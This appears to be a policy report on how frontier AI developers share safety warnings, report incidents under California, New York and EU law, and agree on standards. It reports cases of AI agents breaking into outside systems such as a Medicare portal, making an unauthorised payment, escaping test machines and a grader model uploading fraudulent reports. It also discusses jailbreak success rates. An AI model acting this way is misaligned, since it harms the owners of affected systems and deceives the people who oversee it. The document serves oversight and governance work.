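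Even if the safety benefit is real, sharing reports of copying is an easy test of cooperation, because each company is the victim, wants the copying to stop and loses little by reporting it. Success here is weak evidence that a company would tell its rivals that its own model had deceived its operators.

### The talks of September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been negotiating outside the Forum. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

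OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. In *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), The Straits Times traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an organisation funded mostly by industry should test the most powerful systems before release. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that by late September they planned to proceed without federal oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

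The Chinese journalist 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the AI safety organisation planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have common rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. The plan also includes support for outside testing and the accreditation of auditors. Such rules could make sharing warnings, which is otherwise voluntary, a condition of membership. But the organisers had not decided who could join, and they expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

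Lehane said the three companies didn't need a waiver from competition law to coordinate on safety. This seems to conflict with the caution Meserole described in June, although discussing test standards may carry less legal risk than jointly cutting off customers.

### Why companies stay silent

A company can benefit from other members' warnings without sending any. Suppose each of the Forum's six members could send one report a year. The sender loses 3 units of value in staff time and embarrassment, and every other member gains 2. If all six report, each gains 10 from the others' reports and loses 3 on its own, for a net gain of 7. A member that stays silent while the others report gains the full 10, but if all six stay silent for that reason, none of them gains anything.

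The Frontier Model Forum could show reports only to members that contribute. That would discourage free riding, but it might also encourage members to submit trivial findings to keep their access. The Forum warns that low-value reports can make useful ones harder to find. Excluding a company that doesn't contribute would also leave its users unprotected against flaws that every other member had fixed.

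Legal risk is another obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The Forum adds that companies will share less if a voluntary warning can trigger a legal duty to report or expose them to penalties. Companies may also cite legal risk when their real reasons for not sharing are commercial. In a press release from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar point in support of a bill to protect such sharing, saying that with legal protection, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". If Congress passed the bill and sharing barely increased, competition would be the more likely reason for companies' reluctance.

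The Forum's membership limits how much even frequent sharing can achieve. Just Security notes that the Forum includes neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans for a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing with more companies protects more users but also makes a jailbreak more likely to leak, so the Forum might send newcomers alerts and repaired test sets before it trusts them with working attacks.

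Some findings are too dangerous to share even with existing members. For example, a developer might discover that its model can fill in a missing step in making a weapon, and a precise description of that step would itself be dangerous. A trusted custodian could hold the details, test each company's model, and tell the company only whether its model failed. The company's engineers would then have to design a fix with less information.

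### Signs of a working exchange

Someone judging a sharing arrangement should ask for the log of reports, or ask an independent auditor to examine it if the contents are too sensitive to share.

| Question | Working exchange | Nominal exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends reports? | Every member, including the current leader | One or two members send nearly all of them |
| What do they send? | New flaws, some of them embarrassing | Published jailbreaks and general advice |
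| When do they send it? | Within days of discovery | Shortly before a press release |
| What do recipients do? | Reproduce the flaw, fix it and report back | Acknowledge receipt |
| What happens to the most dangerous findings? | A named person decides who may see what | Each company decides alone, usually to say nothing |

The number of reports is a poor measure on its own, because a collection of 10,000 jailbreaks may contain the same trick thousands of times. The Forum's earliest known exchanges were briefings on jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published, and they would fall mostly in the right-hand column. Its later exchanges may be much better. The Forum could show this without revealing secrets by publishing the number of distinct flaws, the share that recipients reproduced and the median time to a fix.

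The Forum could also run a drill. With the agreement of senior managers, it would give one member's testers a new but harmless jailbreak, such as one that makes models reveal a dummy password. It would not tell the testers or the other companies' security teams that this was an exercise. It would then measure how many days passed before the other five models resisted the jailbreak.

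## Reporting incidents to governments and the public

In incident reporting, a developer tells an authority or the public that a defined type of harmful or dangerous event has happened, often because a law requires it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other about a danger without telling anyone else, but the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, which each developer handles directly with the authorities.

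### Designing a reporting system

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, to collect hospital statistics, and the agent tries to break into a hospital's network. If the break-in makes equipment fail and a patient dies as a result, almost any law would count the event as an incident. If the agent just copies a file, only some laws would count the event. If the hospital's defences stop the agent, the event is a near miss, which could have caused harm but didn't.

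Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so investigators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. But a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm the authority receiving the reports. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better. Its members would have to comply with any legal duty to report, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow.

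The designer must also decide when the deadline starts. A company can't report an event it doesn't know about, so most laws count from the day of discovery, which gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A short deadline helps victims protect themselves, but the first report may be wrong about the cause. The Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company has finished its investigation. One solution is to ask for a few facts immediately and the rest later. California's form, for example, requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the developer can amend the report afterwards.

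An authority that receives incident reports needs staff who read them and can act on them. It must then decide how much to publish. Companies may be more candid if their reports stay secret, but then other developers can't learn from them. Employees who report incidents also need protection, because an engineer may know about an incident that managers would prefer not to report.

### The laws in California, New York and Europe

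California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, or SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), uses California's definition of an incident but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting one. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI safety law, according to *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026).

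The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets a deadline in days, and OpenAI has signed the code in full, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
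|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Reportable events | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model's files, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
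| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | From awareness of the model's role: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and national authorities |
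| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Reports go to authorities, not the public |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the events they require developers to report count only if someone has already been injured or the harm has reached that scale. If a thief copied all of a frontier model's files, the developer would not have to report it under this definition unless someone was injured or the harm became catastrophic.

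Deception is the only type of incident that counts even if nobody is harmed. It counts only if the model deceived its own developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk by doing so. A model that hacks a stranger's computer but leaves an honest record for its developer doesn't meet this definition.

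The states' fines are small. They apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but don't face these fines. New York's deadline is also stricter because a company can't postpone it by delaying a formal finding once it has enough facts to suspect an incident.

A developer can also bind itself to report more. The California Legislature made it an offence, with the same fine, for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, so a promise in that framework to report near misses would be enforceable. But the rule also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already has a section on external reporting of critical safety incidents.

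### What developers disclosed in 2026

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, as Axios reported. Nobody is known to have been injured, and no known damage came near $1 billion, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report unless the models had also deceived OpenAI. The European code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, but reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed one. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the attack, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve the evidence, according to The Next Web.

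After reviewing its own tests, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered outside systems. As with Hugging Face, the incidents caused no known injury or catastrophic damage that would have triggered California's duty to report them.

A group of independent researchers made the next case public: OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI then confirmed it. The company had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their developer didn't want, rather than as a security incident. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. The Next Web also points out that the wiki episode doesn't fit any of the European code's categories well.

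OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. In mid-September it published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues inside the company.

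By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but the company discovered or disclosed them months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one June case, a model made a payment during a test from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

The details of these reports are more useful than an anonymised annual count of incidents would be. In another June case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI disclosed that the second model it used to grade the agent's work hadn't consistently marked this behaviour as wrong. Other developers also use models as graders and can now check theirs for the same weakness.

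The most recent case, from 6 October, comes closest to California's definition of deception. A model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. The developer is the first to judge whether this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If it decides that it doesn't, the state may never learn about the incident.

### The Medicare breach

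In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges documents released by the Australian government into a timeline, which shows three delays.

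OpenAI's security team, reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs, had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

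Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). He also told Sam Altman directly that he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

The table applies each law to the case. The dates assume that OpenAI first had enough information on 12 August. If it knew earlier, each deadline would have been earlier too.

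| Law | Did OpenAI have to report? | Deadline if it did | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, since there was no known injury or deception of OpenAI | 27 August | California |
| RAISE Act | No, since it wasn't in force, and its definition is the same as California's | 15 August | New York |
| AI Act and code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | EU AI Office and national authorities |

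It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it regulates models that companies place on the European market. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover an internal agent whose victim was in Australia.

All three deadlines fall before the day OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the US federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. Services Australia would have depended on American or European officials to forward the warning. Meanwhile, the weakness in its portal remained open to anyone else who found it.

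A duty to notify the victim would have helped more than a shorter deadline for telling California. Such a duty could require a developer to contact the owner of the affected system and the country's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours of finding good evidence of a break-in. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* would already allow much of this. It covers flaws that the company finds in other people's systems, and in some circumstances it lets the company inform national cybersecurity bodies without the owner's consent.

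OpenAI didn't know about the breach during the first and longest delay, so faster notification would not have shortened it. To detect a breach sooner, a developer has to monitor its agents as they work. According to Forlini, OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations.

### Lessons from aviation

The Forum says AI developers could learn from the aviation industry. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood its landing instructions near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

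The US Federal Aviation Administration then set up a confidential scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Analysts there remove identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards and add reports to a database that anyone can search. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

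NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million in total. With that many reports, analysts can notice when many crews misread the same chart. But the total does not measure how dangerous flying is, because reporting is voluntary.

An AI version would lack several of the conditions that make this work in aviation. There are tens of thousands of airline pilots, so removing a name from a report hides who made the mistake, but readers could often guess which frontier developer had sent a report. The AI laws also offer companies less protection. Neither California's law nor New York's bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer that files it. California's emergency office doesn't impose the fines, but it can share reports widely within government, and the state's attorney general handles employees' reports and sues for penalties.

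Air crashes are also hard to hide, and an independent agency investigates them. An airline that ignores near misses risks a public inquiry after a crash. But an AI agent can break into a system and leave evidence only in a log that nobody reads.

AI developers can record almost everything an agent does and search those records later. This gives them an advantage over aviation, where a near miss between two aircraft may exist only in the crews' memories. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching such records.

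Reporting by individuals is the part of aviation's scheme that the AI industry could copy most easily. Thousands of engineers and testers could report near misses to a body that cannot punish them or their employers. SB 53's new protections are narrower. They cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. A tester who reports a harmless but instructive failure may not be protected.

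### Whether disclosure punishes honest companies

OpenAI has published more about its agents' misconduct than the law clearly required. Its disclosures drew hostile headlines and a rebuke from a prime minister, and its breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A rival that never searched its old logs would have avoided these consequences, so companies have a reason to search and publish less.

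OpenAI's critics objected to delay as well as to the incidents. Albanese complained about how long the company had waited. The wiki story was more damaging because outsiders told it first and Reuters then reported that OpenAI's leaders had already known.

This argument only works if hidden incidents are likely to come out. Suppose disclosure does a company 4 units of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble, while exposure after a cover-up does 10. Hiding the incident is less harmful to the company if the chance of exposure is below 40%. If the law halves the harm from disclosure, for example by reducing fines for companies that report promptly, the threshold falls to 20%. Outsiders could see the posts on the wiki, but they would have had little chance of discovering an unauthorised payment in OpenAI's internal logs, so fear of exposure is a weak incentive to report incidents like that.

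A law requiring every developer to report incidents would help, because a company that reports would no longer stand out as the only one with problems. The law also has to require developers to look for incidents, because otherwise a company with poor monitoring will look safer than it is. Regulators could give companies some protection for incidents they find and report quickly, and reserve the largest penalties for companies that conceal incidents or don't monitor at all. Aviation's limited immunity follows similar logic. Full immunity would go too far, since a reckless company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

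### Detecting under-reporting

A low number of reports could mean that a company's agents behave well or that nobody is checking. The dates of incidents and of their discovery help to show which. If outsiders keep finding incidents before the developer does, or if months pass between an event and its discovery, the developer is probably missing others. Both happened in 2026. OpenAI's cases are concentrated in May and June, perhaps because its agents behaved worse in those months or because its reviewers searched those months more thoroughly.

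Comparing totals between companies is risky for the same reason. OpenAI's 19 cases include an unauthorised payment and false reports as well as break-ins, so a company that publishes only break-ins would have a shorter list even if its models behaved identically. A company that runs many agents and reports no incidents deserves more suspicion than a company that publishes either kind of list.

An auditor could measure the gap by reading a random sample of a company's agent logs. Suppose the auditor finds 20 reportable events in the sample, and the company had already reported 8 of them. That suggests the company reports about 40% of its incidents. If it has reported 40 in total, the true number is probably around 100, though with such a small sample it could plausibly be from 65 to 180. This estimate may be too low, because the auditor is likely to miss the same well-hidden events that the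 company missed.

California's first annual summary, which the state can issue from January 2027, will be a cruder check. If it lists fewer serious incidents than the companies have already made public, the reason may be that the legal definition excludes most of the events that alarmed people in 2026, so the difference alone won't prove that anyone broke the law.

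## Agreeing on common standards and tests

Two frontier developers' safety test results are comparable only if both companies define the dangerous ability the same way, set the same limit and test under the same conditions. Otherwise, if developers agree not to release a model "above the biological weapons threshold", each can choose a threshold that its own model hasn't reached.

### Two models "below the threshold"

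A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. METR, an evaluation non-profit, compared 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several of the biological thresholds it quotes look alike, and none of these includes a number. Anthropic's covered a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon. OpenAI's covered "meaningful" help to similar people, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline was a world without generative AI, and Microsoft asked whether a model gave "meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science education.

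The choice of baseline can decide a test's result. Suppose 10% of novices complete a simulated laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25% with today's free AI models and 30% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only 5 compared with today's free models. The second comparison measures what this release adds, but a long series of models could each pass it by adding a little while the total danger kept growing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question that may need a common answer across the industry.

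Companies can use the same definition and still test differently. Suppose companies A and B agree that a model is below the threshold if it answers fewer laboratory questions correctly than human experts do. A uses 100 published multiple-choice questions and asks each one once, testing the version of its model that customers use. B commissions 100 unpublished questions that need written answers. It gives its model search tools and several attempts, and tests a "low-refusal" version, which developers keep for testing because it seldom declines a request. The table shows invented results for A's model.

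| Test conditions | A's model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| A's questions, one attempt, safeguards on (A's published result) | 38% | 60% |
| A's questions, one attempt, safeguards off | 55% | 60% |
| A's questions, tools and several attempts, safeguards off | 68% | 60% |
| B's questions, tools and several attempts, safeguards off | 52% | 50% |

B's own model scored 46% under the conditions in the last row. A's model looks safer in the published results, where it scores 22 points below the experts and B's scores only 4 points below. But A's model had refused 30 questions, 17 of which it could answer. When A tests its model using B's method, it scores higher than both B's model and the experts. With only 100 questions, chance can move a score by about 10 points either way, so a careful standard would treat the results for both models as inconclusive.

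Elicitation is the effort a tester spends drawing out a model's abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, testers should match that effort to what a realistic attacker could do. Testing with safeguards on is useful for measuring how well a product resists misuse, but such a result would mean little if a thief copied the model or a user found a jailbreak. The Forum also acknowledges that developers run and score even the same published tests inconsistently.

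Companies have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor, but outsiders have begun to make fairer comparisons across companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI in July 2026, compares four models under identical attacks. The testers found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they defeated the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

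Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how well 54 models resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% against Neon, so a common standard also has to specify the number of attempts. This test measures the safeguards on finished products. Comparing the models' underlying abilities requires versions that rarely refuse requests, which developers control.

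### From issue brief to legal standard

A standard usually starts as a proposal from a few specialists and gains authority as more people review it.

| Stage | Who takes part | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue brief | A few companies' specialists and an industry body's staff | Suggests terms and categories | The Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds, May 2025 |
| Best practice | Member companies, often with outside experts | Recommends a method that companies may ignore | The Forum's report on capability assessments, April 2025 |
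| Formal standard | Experts from companies, universities and governments; national standards bodies vote | Sets requirements that an auditor can check | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI, December 2023 |
| Legal presumption of compliance | Legislators and regulators | Authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers | Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act |

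A proposal can stop at any stage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, most of which belong in the first two rows. The Forum also tries to influence work in the third row. In September 2025, it commented on an outline for an AI testing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which prepares such drafts for formal standards bodies to develop.

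A scale for rating jailbreaks shows the early stages of agreeing on a common standard. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of the flaws researchers report and set their own timetables for fixing them. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had developed with partners (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). By November the Forum had its own version, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover.

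Executives from five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all except Meta, endorsed the jailbreak severity scale in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The public can comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they don't, companies will continue to disagree about severity even with a shared scale.

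### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is the nearest thing to a shared standard with legal weight. Independent experts drafted it with companies, academics and civil society groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. This is weaker than the effect of a harmonised standard, which would create a presumption that companies following it comply. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

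*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to make them apply the code consistently.

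The code standardises a company's procedures much more than its limits. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, each signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. But the company chooses the tiers, and the code calls for thorough elicitation without prescribing a common set of questions, so two companies could both follow Measure 4.1 and still publish thresholds that nobody can compare. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, which the drafters had considered and which might have narrowed this gap. California's law has the same limitation because it requires large developers to publish their own thresholds.

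### Standards bodies and government testers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write global AI standards through a joint committee. A company can be certified under their standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers its management procedures, not whether a model is below a biological risk threshold. Formal definitions can still make tests more consistent. For example, MLCommons, an industry group that runs a jailbreak benchmark, takes its concept of a jailbreak from a forthcoming update to ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terms.

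The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The Commission's 2023 request covered "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, rather than frontier models, and the bodies missed its original deadline of April 2025. The code of practice serves in place of a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

Government institutes can make testing more uniform without waiting for a formal standard. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Two companies that use it with the same questions, settings and scoring rules can repeat each other's tests. The institute's American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST.

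Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which may add tests to CAISI's. According to 李, some people in the planning group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex testing. The group hasn't settled how the two bodies would divide the work. The Authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Stan reported that the organisers had not set out its enforcement powers as of late September.

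In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). 李 reports that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

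On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord. They made promises about internal controls and audits, and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, although its text allows that governments may later turn the measures into law. Its main advantage is that it includes Meta, which the Authority's organisers expect to leave out of their first assessments, and xAI, which doesn't belong to the Forum. Regular meetings could give these companies a say in common tests, but the promise to meet doesn't oblige them to adopt any.

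Another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles for "human-centred" AI development, followed in December. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Principles this broad would not settle the disagreement between companies A and B.

### Whether companies should write their own standards

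Speed is one argument for letting companies lead. The jailbreak scale took about four months to go from Anthropic's draft to the Forum's first version, while the European standards bodies had nearly two years and still missed their deadline. But independent experts finished the EU code in less than a year, so it's possible to move quickly without industry control. The jailbreak scale was also easier to agree on because it isn't binding.

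The argument from expertise is stronger. Developers know which elicitation techniques work on their newest models, and they can test versions without safeguards. An outside committee with access only to public products might base a standard on outdated methods. This is a good reason to involve developers in writing the standard, but it doesn't mean they should set the limits.

Critics worry that companies will agree only on what the least careful member already does. The Forum's report on capability assessments gives some support for this worry. It recommends low-refusal models and serious elicitation, but allows that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid", so Company A could argue that its test qualifies. FAR.AI, by contrast, built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards from defences that developers already use in their products. Some developers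 use much better defences than others, so a minimum based on existing practice can still be demanding for those with weaker defences.

Standards can also keep newcomers out. 李 reports concern within the industry that the planned Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might have little say in its rules. Some tests are harder for a start-up to afford than for a large company. The Forum describes realistic simulations, in which novices attempt a task with and without a model's help, as extremely resource intensive.

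The tests can be designed to reduce this burden. A developer whose model is clearly weaker than one that has already passed a full assessment may need only to compare the two on standard benchmarks. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which spares most small companies, and METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) gives others a template based mainly on that chapter. Cohere, whose chief executive accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel", signed the EU code. This suggests smaller developers may accept common rules more readily when their largest competitors don't write them.

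### Whether a standard changes behaviour

The simplest way to check whether a standard adds anything is to compare its requirements with what each company did before it. If every member already met every requirement, the standard only describes current practice. It may still stop companies from getting worse, and it gives newcomers something to copy, but it should not count as a new safety measure.

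Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. Only a few companies had done so before the summit, and METR counted 12 that had by December 2025. Of those 12 frameworks, only nine set capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. Some companies might have published a framework even without the commitments, because rivals were doing so and regulation was approaching.

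A test standard is more likely to affect decisions if a bad result has a consequence. The Forum presents its jailbreak scale as an aid to setting priorities. A rule requiring companies to fix any jailbreak with the highest rating within, say, seven days would go further, because outsiders could tell whether they had complied. Before accepting a standard, a company can ask its rivals which of their past releases would have failed. If none would have, the limit may be too generous or the tests too easy.

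It also helps to compare companies that adopt a standard with those that don't. If the EU code's signatories test more thoroughly than they did before August 2025, and Meta has improved just as much without signing, the signatures probably made little difference. The AI Act itself might still have caused the improvement, because it binds Meta too.

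## Writing a commitment that others can check

Two companies can use a shared test to measure a dangerous ability in the same way. Each company still has to promise what it will do about the result, precisely enough that an outsider can tell whether it kept the promise.

### The eight parts of a commitment

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. One of its commitments, in Mascellino's summary, is that companies should "ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The aim is clear, but a company could dispute the meaning of almost every word. "Ensure" might mean that no break-in ever happens, or only that the company took reasonable steps to prevent one. "Unintended" depends on what the developer later claims to have intended.

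In the table, part of this clause becomes a promise about cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's models escaped from this kind of test before attacking Hugging Face.

| Part | Question | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who makes the promise? | The company, its subsidiaries and any contractor that runs tests for it |
| Act | What must they do? | Run every evaluation of hacking ability on machines with no route to the internet |
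| Measured quantity | What does the verifier count? | Connections from those machines to anything outside the test network |
| Threshold | How many are too many? | One |
| Evidence | What does the verifier see? | Network logs that the testing team can't edit, and a list of all such evaluations |
| Verifier | Who decides? | An auditor approved by the other signatories |
| Deadline | By when? | Logs every month; notice of any connection within 72 hours of discovery |
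| Consequence | What follows a breach? | No further evaluations of this kind until the auditor confirms a repair, and a fixed payment to a fund for victims |

The list of evaluations is as important as the logs. Clean logs show only that nothing escaped from the machines the auditor knows about, so the auditor also needs a way to find tests the company left off the list.

The new clause is much narrower than the original and would not have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal while researching medical spending, because that agent wasn't taking a hacking test. Agents that work on the internet need a second clause based on a different measure, such as the share of tasks in which an agent enters a system without permission. A threshold of zero would be hard to check. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen task logs and finds no break-in, the true rate is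 probably below 1 in 1,000, but a company that runs 10 million tasks could still have thousands of break-ins. The drafters could keep the original sentence as a statement of purpose and use it to settle disputes about the precise clauses.

### The record since 2023

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models before release with help from independent experts and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a model. The commitments didn't specify what evidence a company had to publish.

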